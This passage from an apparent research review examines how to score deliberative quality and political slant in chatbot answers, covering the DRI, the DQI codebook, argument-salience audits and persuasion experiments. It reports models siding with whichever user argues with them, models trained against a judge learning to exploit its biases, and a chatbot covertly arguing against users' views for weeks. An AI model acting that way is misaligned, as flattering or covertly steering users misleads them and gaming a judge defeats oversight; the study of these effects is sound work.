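A model's score also appears to depend on how well its answers fit those of the people in each case. A model that connected considerations to policies sensibly, but in a way the group had not thought of, would get a low score, as would a thoughtful person who had missed the assembly. The study is therefore a good test of whether a model can stand in for absent citizens, but a weaker test of whether it reasons well.

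The absolute scores are hard to interpret because chance affects them strongly. Under the formula above, people answering at random would score about 0.1 on a survey with 30 considerations and five policies, and above 0.3 with nine policies, because chance correlations between longer lists tend to be closer to zero. A score of 0.34 could therefore be respectable on one survey and no better than guessing on another.

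*deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the DRI, includes a test that compares a group's score with scores from shuffled answers. The package offers an original and an adjusted formula, so readers need to know which one a study used before they compare its scores with another study's. Comparing people with models on the same survey, or one group before and after a discussion, largely avoids this problem.

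An earlier study, *Triage Against the Machine* by Veri and Niemeyer, was more negative. It used the DRI on a single issue, the regulation of human genome editing, and concluded that AI "dramatically fails to match human deliberation". Veri and Niemeyer both helped develop the index, and Veri was later the first examiner of Flechtner's master's thesis. These connections don't make any of the results wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the DRI would be valuable.

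### Do form and reasoning really come apart?

*The Deliberative Deficit* concludes that models match people on the form of deliberation but fall short on reasoning together, so good form doesn't prove good reasoning. Flechtner connects this to the "facsimile problem", which Haas and colleagues described in a 2026 *Nature* article on moral competence in language models. A model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, and readers may not be able to tell the difference from its text alone. Flechtner sees a group version of this in his transcripts. The agents acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions.

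The argument needs both measurements to be sound. AQuA gives its largest weights to proposing a solution and to justification. On the published scale, a speech with top marks for those two features and nothing else would score

$$5 \times \frac{3(0.395) + 3(0.290) + 1.67}{4.99 + 1.67} \approx 2.80$$

This is close to the model groups' average of 2.94. Agents that write detailed policy proposals could therefore reach a human-level score without engaging with anyone. AQuA has one advantage over a chatbot judge because it can't favour its own writing. But people would need to score a sample of the agents' speeches to show that AQuA works on such text.

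One weakness of the DRI is that the result depends on which statements the researchers put in the survey. If a survey left out the consideration that changed people's minds about a policy, their new preferences would look inconsistent. In *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, the master's thesis that Veri examined, Flechtner (2025) warns that researchers usually draw the statements from a few interviews and a limited sample of media coverage, and that the lack of standardisation makes results harder to compare.

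Conformity can also raise the DRI, as Niemeyer and colleagues accept, if people conform on both considerations and policies. They reply that participants answer in private, and that pairs who still disagreed on both also became more consistent. This defence is reasonable for human forums, but it doesn't help with near-copies of a model, because five agents that gave identical answers would score a perfect 1 before any discussion. A small gain could mean that the agents reasoned badly or that they had few differences to reconcile, and the DRI can't distinguish between the two.

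The index also does not assess whether the considerations are true. A group that shared the same false beliefs and drew the same conclusions from them would score very well. Flechtner acknowledges other gaps, including power and the kinds of communication that Young defended, and he treats passing all three of his measures as necessary for deliberation but not sufficient. This requirement is too strict for copies of one model, which lack diversity from the start.

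Jang's experiments are better evidence that language models can produce the form of deliberation without interacting, because they use neither AQuA nor the DRI. GPT-6 Sol agents that could see only their own earlier turns averaged 2.15 out of 3 for justification, compared with 1.95 in the debates. They also scored slightly higher on the common good (1.43 against 1.34) and respect (1.28 against 1.25). In five of the six models tested, the isolated groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as the debating groups.

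The team compared individual groups and found that hearing other agents changed about one agent's final position for every three groups of six, beyond what random variation would produce. But the agents gave little weight to their peers' arguments. The same counterargument persuaded 93 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's agents when a label presented it as the agent's own last turn, 75 per cent when it had no label, and 18 per cent when it was attributed to another participant.

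Someone talking alone can still justify a proposal well, so these results don't mean that the DQI's categories are faulty. But high marks for justification and respect don't show that the speakers influenced one another.

The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that the form of a transcript is a poor guide to what happened between the speakers. Supporting the broader claim that models can't reason together about contested questions would require groups with real differences, prompts that let agents change their minds, and a fairer comparison with humans. The models Flechtner used are also about a year old.

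Even the narrower conclusion matters less for a single answer, because there was no exchange to overlook and a user can judge the reasons for a rent cap without knowing how the model arrived at them. Flechtner distinguishes between using a model as a tool and treating it as a participant whose judgement counts in its own right. For a tool, he thinks the important things are the procedural quality of the text and its effect on people's own reasoning. A codebook measures the procedural quality, but measuring the effect requires experiments on users.

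The facsimile problem does affect answers that describe their own reasoning. If a chatbot writes that it has carefully weighed both sides and favours a cap, a coder can't check whether it weighed them and shouldn't give credit for the claim. The coder should instead score the objections the answer raises and the replies it gives.

Model discussions may be more useful for finding arguments than for predicting what people would decide. Jang's agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters eventually gave reasons for both sides. The team suggests using such discussions to find arguments for people to inspect, although it had no benchmark for whether those arguments cover what real groups care about. The low diversity of Flechtner's mixed groups is a reason for caution, since someone who asks three companies' chatbots about rent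 control may get three well-argued answers that all leave out the same objection.

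## Tests of whether good form can carry a slant

Someone who reads a polite, well-argued answer about rent control can't easily tell what it left out, and neither can a coder who scores only its form. A well-formed answer can favour one side in at least four ways:

- It can choose which arguments appear, for instance by giving three benefits of a rent cap and one drawback.
- It can give one side the stronger versions, explaining step by step how a cap protects tenants but reducing the worry about building to "developers dislike it".
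- It can frame the question. "Should the city protect families from sudden rent rises?" and "Should the city set the price of private property?" describe the same policy.
- It can leave out a position, such as housing vouchers, by treating a cap and no cap as the only choices.

### Three arguments against one

This invented answer argues for a cap:

> The city should cap yearly rent increases. Tenants could stay near their jobs because rents would not rise faster than pay. Children could stay in their schools because fewer families would have to move. Households could save because they would know next year's rent. Opponents raise an important concern about new building.

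A DQI coder should give the answer the top code for justification, which requires only two complete reasons. The answer also gets the top code for respect toward counterarguments, because it calls the objection important. Yet it uses 37 of its 52 words to argue for the cap and eight to mention the objection, and it never explains why a cap might discourage building.

Its mirror image argues against a cap:

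> The city should not cap yearly rent increases. Developers could keep building, because new flats would earn a normal return. Owners could keep up repairs, because rents would cover the cost. Newcomers could find a flat, because tenants would move when their needs changed. Supporters of a cap raise an important concern about rising rents.

| Category | For the cap | Against the cap |
|---|---|---|
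| Participation | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 3 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 | 0 |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for demands | Not coded | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 3 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 0 |
| Total (0 to 9) | 7 | 7 |

The only difference is in respect for demands, which isn't part of the total.

This is how the DQI is supposed to work. But if a chatbot gives the first answer to everyone who asks, its average is 7, and the scores don't show that users never see the second answer. Developers' mirrored prompts wouldn't reveal this either if the chatbot wrote both answers equally well on request, so an auditor also has to ask the neutral question and see which answer the chatbot gives.

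### Political values in the codes

Scores in two categories depend more on an answer's political content. Suppose the first answer said "Hard-working tenants on low incomes" instead of "Tenants". Mentioning people on low incomes counts as an appeal to the common good, and "hard-working" is a positive remark about a group the policy would help. The total rises from 7 to the maximum of 9, although the argument hasn't changed.

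There is a good case that giving a point for mentioning the poor favours egalitarian positions. People who want rent control or higher benefits will usually mention the poor anyway, but Steenbergen and colleagues look for an explicit statement about society as a whole when they score a utilitarian appeal.

The group respect category is also lopsided, because it covers only the groups a policy would help. "Decent tenants need protection from greedy landlords" would get the top code, while "the city should not subsidise idle tenants" would get the lowest. The insult to landlords could lower the score for counterarguments, but only if the coder thinks landlords are making the objection.

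Defenders of the codes can reply that both sides can appeal to the common good. An opponent of the cap could write that the whole city would have fewer homes, or that newcomers on low incomes would suffer most. Either sentence would earn the same point as the supporter's, because concern for the poor adds no more to the total than concern for everyone. The opponent could also praise the newcomers. And asking people to justify a policy by more than their own interests is not a particularly left-wing idea.

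This reply works for conclusions but not for reasons, because an argument based only on property rights still can't earn the point. If a chatbot defended the cap on welfare grounds and opposed it on rights grounds, the two answers would get different scores even if they were equally good.

Dropping both categories would remove this bias, but answers that appeal only to one group's interests would no longer lose marks for it. Suppose a chatbot told a landlord, "The city should scrap the cap, because you could charge more rent and because your flat would sell for a higher price." This answer would get the top code for justification because it gives two complete reasons. Only the common-good category penalises it for offering nothing to people who don't own flats. It might be fairer to score instead whether an answer gives a reason that someone outside the benefiting group could accept, and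 to count rights as well as welfare. Coders could also penalise contempt for any group, whether the policy helps or harms it.

### What one kind phrase is worth

The rule for counterarguments gives the top code for an explicitly positive remark about an objection, even if negative remarks accompany it. A coder who applied it literally to the worry that caps discourage building would give these codes:

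| What the answer says about the objection | Code |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although someone has raised it | 0 |
| "That objection is wrong, because the cap exempts new flats." | 1 |
| "Opponents say that caps discourage building." | 2 |
| "Opponents raise an important concern, though their argument is nonsense." | 3 |

The only reply that includes a reason scores lower than a bare report and lower than an insult that begins with a compliment. In a milder, real example from the 1998 Commons debate, Laura Moffatt challenged Teresa Gorman's account of how the House treated young women. Gorman acknowledged the challenge with "I hear what the hon. Lady says", and the coders gave her a 2.

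This matters more for chatbots than for MPs, because a developer can train a chatbot to score higher. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that models trained against a model judge may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of writing better answers. It cites evidence that such judges prefer longer answers, an authoritative tone and a fluent style.

A model trained on the 2003 rules could learn to give two reasons, mention people on low incomes, praise them, and call every objection important. None of this would change which arguments it chose. It might also learn never to call a bad argument wrong, since doing so could lower its score by two points. Once every model had learned the formula, the scores would no longer distinguish between them.

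Reserving the top code for answers that reply to objections with reasons would block the easiest way to game the score, but an auditor would still have to check which objections the model had left out.

### Measuring which arguments get the space

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured how prominent arguments were in models' answers. They used 28 topics for which a professional debater had written 243 main arguments, split almost evenly between the two sides. They asked eight models a neutral question on each topic, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and analysed 6,645 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled whether each answer asserted an argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Its labels agreed with those of two human annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other.

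For each argument $a$, they also calculated the share of the answer devoted to it:

$$\lambda(a) = \frac{S(a)}{W}$$

Here $W$ is the length of the answer in words and $S(a)$ is the number of words that develop argument $a$. Words that develop two arguments count half towards each, and attributions and hedges don't count. In the invented answer that favours a cap, little of the objection would count except "new building".

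Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan then labelled the sides libertarian or authoritarian on 19 social topics, and left or right on nine economic ones. All eight models gave more space to libertarian and left-wing arguments, and were more likely to keep them when the word limit was tight. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5 per cent of the time on the social topics, and with a left-wing one 57.3 per cent of the time on the economic topics. They dismissed the opening argument 9.6 per cent of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0 per cent of the time when it was libertarian.

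This is the most direct evidence that an answer can include both sides and still lean. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not assess whether the arguments were sound, so the lean doesn't prove unfairness. A model that gave more space to better arguments would also lean if those arguments were on one side. The economic results rest on only nine topics, and only points on one debater's list count as arguments.

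### Summaries that leave people out

Omissions are easier to detect in summaries, because researchers know what text the model was given. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. A small model trained on people's ratings of summaries scored how neutral each summary was and how well it represented each opinion.

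The 18 models' neutrality scores differed by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a follow-up, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

Models may represent self-described minorities less well only because these people express themselves less clearly, so the researchers also used an algorithm to pick out unusual opinions. With this method, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods picked mostly different people, but most models represented both groups less well, and randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. This makes the finding fairly convincing, though the effect is small. A summary of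 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and rare opinions are an obvious candidate.

The trained judge's scores correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though all the off-the-shelf models did much worse. A summary could also sound neutral to a reader who didn't know that someone else's view was missing. An auditor checking a single chatbot answer has no original opinions to compare it with, and so must first draw up a list of positions.

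### Positions that appear later in a conversation

A chatbot's first answer might be balanced only because nobody has pressed it yet. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to whether the earth is round. Another model played a user who supported a claim about the topic, opposed it or was undecided. Over five turns, the simulated user kept asking for an opinion in one version, and in the other debated the topic without ever asking for one.

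In a sample of the debates with undecided users, the models took a side in about 8 per cent of their first replies. By the fifth turn, they took a side about as often as models asked direct questions, which had reached 96 per cent by the fourth turn. An audit of only the first replies would have missed nearly all of these positions.

When users argued for a side, most models agreed with them, so the longer conversations don't necessarily show what the models had thought all along. The median model sided with both the supporter and the opponent of the same claim on 50 per cent of topics under direct questioning and on 79 per cent in debates. Llama 4 Maverick held a consistent position on 21 per cent of topics when asked directly and on under 3 per cent in debates. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 mostly kept their positions. Individual results are noisy, since two identical runs gave the same verdict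 only 79 per cent of the time.

The DQI could reward this kind of agreement. In a debate about abortion, Opus 4.6 told a user who supported decriminalisation, "You've built a substantially strong argument." A coder who applied the respect codes to the user's arguments would give that remark the highest score. Deliberation requires people to concede good points, but a model that concedes to two opposing users on the same question is probably adapting to each user. A better test of its reply is whether it supplies the arguments the user left out.

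A single loaded question can shift a model's answer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording that favoured one designated side shifted nine models' positions towards it by an average of 0.74 points from a survey baseline, while wording that favoured the other side shifted them by only 0.23 points. An auditor who tried only one of the two wordings could therefore badly misjudge how easily wording shifts a model's position, though the design can't show whether the difference comes from the models' own politics. These figures also don't measure how an answer frames the question for its reader.

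### Do model coders mark politics as well as form?

If the coder is also a language model, its political slant could affect the scores. Nobody seems to have published the clearest test, which would give model coders pairs of arguments with the same structure but opposite politics and compare the DQI codes the two arguments receive.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, came closest to such a test. They asked four models to classify 200 immigration statements from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral on the subject. The models saw each statement without a party label and with each of four parties' labels. The Green Party's label raised the chance of a "positive" verdict by 13.9 percentage points, and the label of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) raised the chance of a "negative" verdict by 17.2 points. In an earlier experiment, human coders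 had reacted only to the labels of the two parties at the extremes, but the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right labels.

Some of this may be sensible, since one statement called for "a modern and objective immigration policy", which probably means something different coming from the Greens than from the FPÖ. But a party label shouldn't affect whether a speaker has given a complete reason. The experiment therefore shows that models use political cues when they code statements, but not that they would misuse them when scoring deliberative quality. The models tested are also more than two years old.

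Other evidence points in several directions:

- A model gave 85 per cent agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, but 0 per cent when it was attributed to "a person from China", according to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The result comes from an experiment with four models, and most of the average scores in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) were between 0.8 and 1, so this drop was extreme.
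- Models tend to rate left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones, according to research reviewed in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). Real outlets differ in quality as well as politics, so this is weaker evidence than swapping labels on the same text.
- In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated debaters' arguments as clearer and better supported when they contradicted the debaters' own prior beliefs. A higher score for form therefore needn't reveal which side a model favours.
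- In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, hiding the countries' names from two model judges had only a minor effect on their scores.

Using judges with different politics may not solve the problem. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judge models, chosen from across the political range it had observed, on three control texts. The judges gave the left-leaning text an average of +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. They agreed closely, yet all of them apparently scored the balanced text as leaning somewhat left. This was only one text, and it may have leaned slightly left. But the result illustrates the warning by Shizgal and colleagues that agreement between judges doesn't make their scores valid, and it casts some doubt on their hope that models from different companies will have different biases.

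### A check that combines the measures

Mirrored prompts are a good first test. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a model as a judge to grade 12,318 pairs of texts that 11 other models had written for and against positions on 14 topics, in 16 languages. The judge graded 14.5 per cent of the pairs as uneven, and in those pairs it rated the text in favour higher 11.5 times as often as the text against. The 11 models also hedged more when they argued against a position.

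"For" did not always mean left-wing, since the positions included national identity and defence operations as well as gender policies. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a general reluctance to argue against things. The Chalmers audit likewise found no clear tendency to oppose. But every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, which suggests that politics matters too. Three judges from different developers graded the same pairs and called between about 3 and 14 per cent of them uneven, but they agreed on the direction. Nobody checked the grades against human ratings.

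An auditor could build on this by scoring the form of each pair with a codebook and calculating the average gap between the two sides. Any political bias in the judge goes straight into that gap, so the auditor also needs anchor texts, which are pairs that readers from both sides consider equally good:

$$\text{corrected gap} = (\bar{s}_{\text{for}} - \bar{s}_{\text{against}})_{\text{chatbot}} - (\bar{s}_{\text{for}} - \bar{s}_{\text{against}})_{\text{anchors}}$$

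Suppose a chatbot's texts average 5.0 for rent control and 4.4 against it on the DQI's 0-to-6 total. If the same judge gives the anchors for and against rent control 4.8 and 4.4, the judge accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6-point gap and the chatbot for the remaining 0.2. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses anchors in a related way, asking a judge to place an answer on a scale between a left-wing text and a right-wing one.

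A gap that small takes many answers to detect. The 1998 Commons speeches had a standard deviation of 1.7 on this total. If chatbot answers varied as much and were independent, 100 answers per side would leave a margin of error of

$$1.96 \times 1.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.47$$

The auditor would need about 555 answers per side to bring the margin down to 0.2, and more to allow for uncertainty in the anchors.

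The prompts also need to vary in wording. Amayuelas and colleagues measured where each model's neutral texts fell between the texts it wrote for and against the same position. Most of the variation came from different wordings of the same kind of request. In the remaining, systematic variation, the language of the prompt mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. Results from an audit in English therefore can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot's answers in Hindi, although the language effect might come partly from how the prompts were translated.

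Equal form could still hide all four kinds of slant, so the auditor needs further measures, taken from answers to neutral questions as well as from the mirrored pairs:

| Possible slant | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of arguments | Which arguments the answer asserts, dismisses or omits, and how many words each gets | Someone has to write a fair list |
| Unequal strength | Whether people on each side would accept the answer's version of their argument | Needs human readers |
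| Framing | Whether the answer changes when only the question's wording changes, and whose terms it adopts | Few questions have a neutral wording |
| Missing positions | Which policies the answer never mentions | The list of positions can be too narrow |

It is worth paying human readers to judge how strong the arguments are. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave models arguments that earlier studies had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models didn't reliably tell them apart. A model used as a coder could count the words in an argument but fail to detect that the argument is weak.

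Factual accuracy needs its own check because the DQI doesn't measure it. If a chatbot's claims against rent control were wrong more often than its claims for it, the two sets of answers could still score equally well on every measure of form. An auditor should report all these results separately, because in a combined score extra politeness could make up for a missing argument.

### When unequal answers are right

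Mirrored prompts should produce unequal answers when the evidence is unequal, as it is on vaccine safety. The list of arguments can also mislead, because an equal number for each side gives weak arguments as much weight as strong ones. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, more sensibly defines neutrality as a fair and proportionate account of all significant viewpoints that doesn't exaggerate fringe ones.

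"Proportionate" is easy to abuse, though, because anyone accused of slant can say that the evidence favours their side. The auditor should therefore have specialists with different politics judge the evidence before seeing any answers. For rent control, they might agree that there is stronger evidence about its effects on building than on children's schooling. A good answer could then give building more space and more confident wording, and the auditor would not count that as slant.

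Evidence can't justify every imbalance in an answer. It can show how much a rent cap would reduce building, but not how much that matters compared with letting a family stay in its home. An answer that explains the tenant's values at length and calls the owner's values "ideology" is slanted even if all its facts are right.

Researchers can also compare a model's answers across topics. If the answers follow the evidence, their imbalances should favour whichever side the evidence supports on each topic. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that all eight models leaned the same way on average. If specialists rated the evidence behind the study's 243 arguments, researchers could test whether the models still gave more space to left-wing and libertarian arguments when the evidence on both sides was equally good.

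## Experiments on people who talk with models

Even after an auditor has dealt with reliability, culture and slant, a score measures only an answer's text. Auditors score reasoning because they expect good reasoning to help readers, for example by making the other side easier to understand or a one-sided argument easier to spot. But a rent-control answer with four complete justifications might score well and be so long that most users skip to the last line. A text score is useful only if it predicts something that readers gain or lose, and testing that requires experiments on people.

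### DeliberationBench and the polls behind it

Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx built *DeliberationBench* to compare how models influence users with how Deliberative Polls influence participants. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s. They survey a random sample of citizens before and after the citizens read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another.

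The team used 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals included a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and faster use of solar energy, but more than half concerned chatbots, such as whether they should be inoffensive by default. The team recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and a control group talked to it about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. The discussions lasted about ten minutes, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

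For each proposal, the team compared the average shift in opinion with the shift in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both on political questions (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern (p = 0.46 and 0.26). The association is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure its strength. The contrast with the control group is weaker than it looks because that group had only a third as many people, which made its averages noisier and a real association harder to detect.

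Unlike the polls, the conversations with models did not bring people's opinions closer together. The polls on political questions had reduced the standard deviation of opinion by 0.13 points. After the conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on political questions and 0.10 on chatbots. The rise itself was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

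Suppose two people rate a rent cap 4 and 6. After a Deliberative Poll, both rate it 5.5. After talking to a chatbot instead, one rates it 3.5 and the other 7.5. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, so the benchmark's main comparison would show a perfect match, even though the poll closed the gap between the two people and the chatbot doubled it.

Hewitt and his co-authors suspect that models give users the answers they want to hear, but did not test this. Such behavior would fit Nogueira and colleagues' finding that most models side with whoever is arguing with them.

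### Is a Deliberative Poll the right standard?

The main attraction of this standard is that people only have to agree on what counts as a fair way to change opinion, not on where opinion should end up. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt also argue that people in a Deliberative Poll learn relevant facts, hear from opponents, and change their minds mainly for reasons they endorse. They acknowledge that this assumes opinions in the polls shift mostly because of new information, reflection and discussion.

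They also warn developers not to train models towards the benchmark, and want auditors to use it alongside tests of accuracy and of whether models represent different viewpoints fairly. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern, but a perfect correlation isn't the goal, partly because a different random sample of citizens might have shifted differently. A model might also give users information that the poll's participants lacked, and the benchmark would then penalise it for doing so. The warning against training towards the benchmark also seems right because a developer could raise the score by training a model to push users towards the published poll results, which would defeat the purpose of letting people make up their own minds.

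The weakest step in the argument is inferring the quality of the process from the direction in which people's opinions move. If a poll moved people towards solar energy, a chatbot that explained the costs and benefits would probably move its users the same way, but so might one that only repeated slogans in favour of solar energy. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Their experiment didn't include a deliberately one-sided chatbot, which would show whether the benchmark can distinguish such a chatbot from a balanced one.

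The polls and the models could also share a bias. The team concedes that nobody can choose the contents of the briefing materials from a neutral standpoint. Developers train models on much expert writing, which may well include the sources behind those materials. If the briefings and the models left out the same argument against a policy, both would shift opinions in the same direction for the same bad reason. Organisers could check for this by having people with different politics write rival briefings and running the poll with each.

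The six models had similar effects on opinion, with no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that their effects are the same, because each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people. However, participants rated the conversations very differently, finding DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rating GPT-5 lower on most counts. It may therefore be hard to predict an answer's effect on people's opinions from how much they like it.

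If the published data for *DeliberationBench* include the conversations, other researchers could score the models' replies with a codebook and check whether higher scores go with opinion shifts more like those in deliberative polls. This would take little effort, but it would show only a correlation, because users who argue well may also get better answers from a model.

### Do more reasons persuade more people?

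Persuasion experiments come closer to testing the form of an answer, because researchers can tell a model which side to take and vary how it argues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Models that concentrated on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, both did worse than the basic instruction.

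Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but accuracy fell. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. The false claims seem to be a by-product of including more information, not the cause of the persuasion. When the team told a version of Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

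This is a problem for the DQI, which doesn't measure accuracy. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it focused on facts. If even two of them formed complete justifications, it would get the top score for justification, no matter how many of the claims were false.

The finding does not hold consistently for newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave models the same instruction to use facts in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Models tended to persuade less in conversations where they acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs. This is a correlation, and models may hedge more with people who are already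 resisting. If the link is causal, training a model to persuade would make it deliberate worse, because good deliberation includes acknowledging trade-offs.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of reasons more directly by removing possible causes of persuasion one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it. The model's position was the same in every condition:

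| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points or more, so the debate framing might still have a small effect. Without facts, the model's replies also contained many more stories, so the comparison is partly between two ways of arguing. Most conspiracy theories are not contested in the way rent control is, because the evidence usually favors one side.

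In the second experiment, one tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated. On political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger advantage for conversation, which was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. A single answer can influence people, but scoring only the first answer may miss a good part of a chatbot's effect.

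Length also matters, at least when replies are cut severely. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The models shifted opinion 4.6 points further. Eight hours of coaching for the debaters narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the team limited the model to messages of about 51 words, sent at human speed. Costello and colleagues had halved the length of replies without making them less persuasive, but their model still wrote 588 words per conversation and kept two thirds of its claims. The limited model in Hackenburg and Wagner's study wrote about 330 words per conversation.

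Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, again found that information drove shifts in attitude, but no evidence that it drove behaviour such as signing petitions or giving to charity.

Effects are also smaller in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten users of the stealth version never saw the topic mentioned.

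### Changing the form but not the stance

None of these experiments measures what a deliberative codebook is meant to protect. An answer that shifts opinion by ten points may have informed its reader or misled them. An experiment could test this by varying the deliberative form of an answer to a contested question, keeping its stance fixed, and measuring whether readers trust it, understand the other side and notice any slant. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to do all of this, though several cover parts of it.

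*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether people understand the other side. The team had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot that was either adversarial or collaborative. The chatbot's manner made little difference to people who defended their own views. Among people asked to argue against their own views, those with the collaborative chatbot reported taking the other side's perspective more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But saying that you see the other side's perspective is easier than stating its best argument. The team also varied only the manner of the exchange, not the quality of the reasons.

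*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* describes a related set of features, including hedging, stressing points of agreement and acknowledging the opposing view. The 2026 paper cites evidence that models combining these features with active listening can make people more humble about their opinions and more willing to talk to opponents. This supports giving some credit for respect, although a combined treatment can't show which feature caused these changes.

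Trust is a poor measure of understanding because people tend to trust whoever agrees with them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants chose a theory they found partly credible. They rated the arguments of a model that promoted the theory at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for a model that debunked it. They also found the promoting model more collaborative, and it raised their trust in AI more. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot more than one that opposed them, but the chatbots differed in both stance and form, so either could explain the result.

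Enjoyment can also conflict with good discussion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) scored 1,983 people's replies to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party. Replies scored highest when the chatbot supported the other party and disagreed with the person, mainly because people responded more to what it said and elaborated more on points. People were less satisfied with these conversations than with ones where the chatbot supported their own party and agreed with them. A company that kept whichever chatbot style users liked best could therefore end up with worse discussions.

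The evidence suggests that readers get limited help from the text alone in noticing slant. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot. Telling people that it was an AI made no meaningful difference. Telling them that it was trying to persuade them, and how, cut its effect from about 13 points to 6 and led them to rate the conversation as more manipulative. The chatbot's instructions were identical in every group, so many people had evidently not recognised the full extent of the persuasion on their own.

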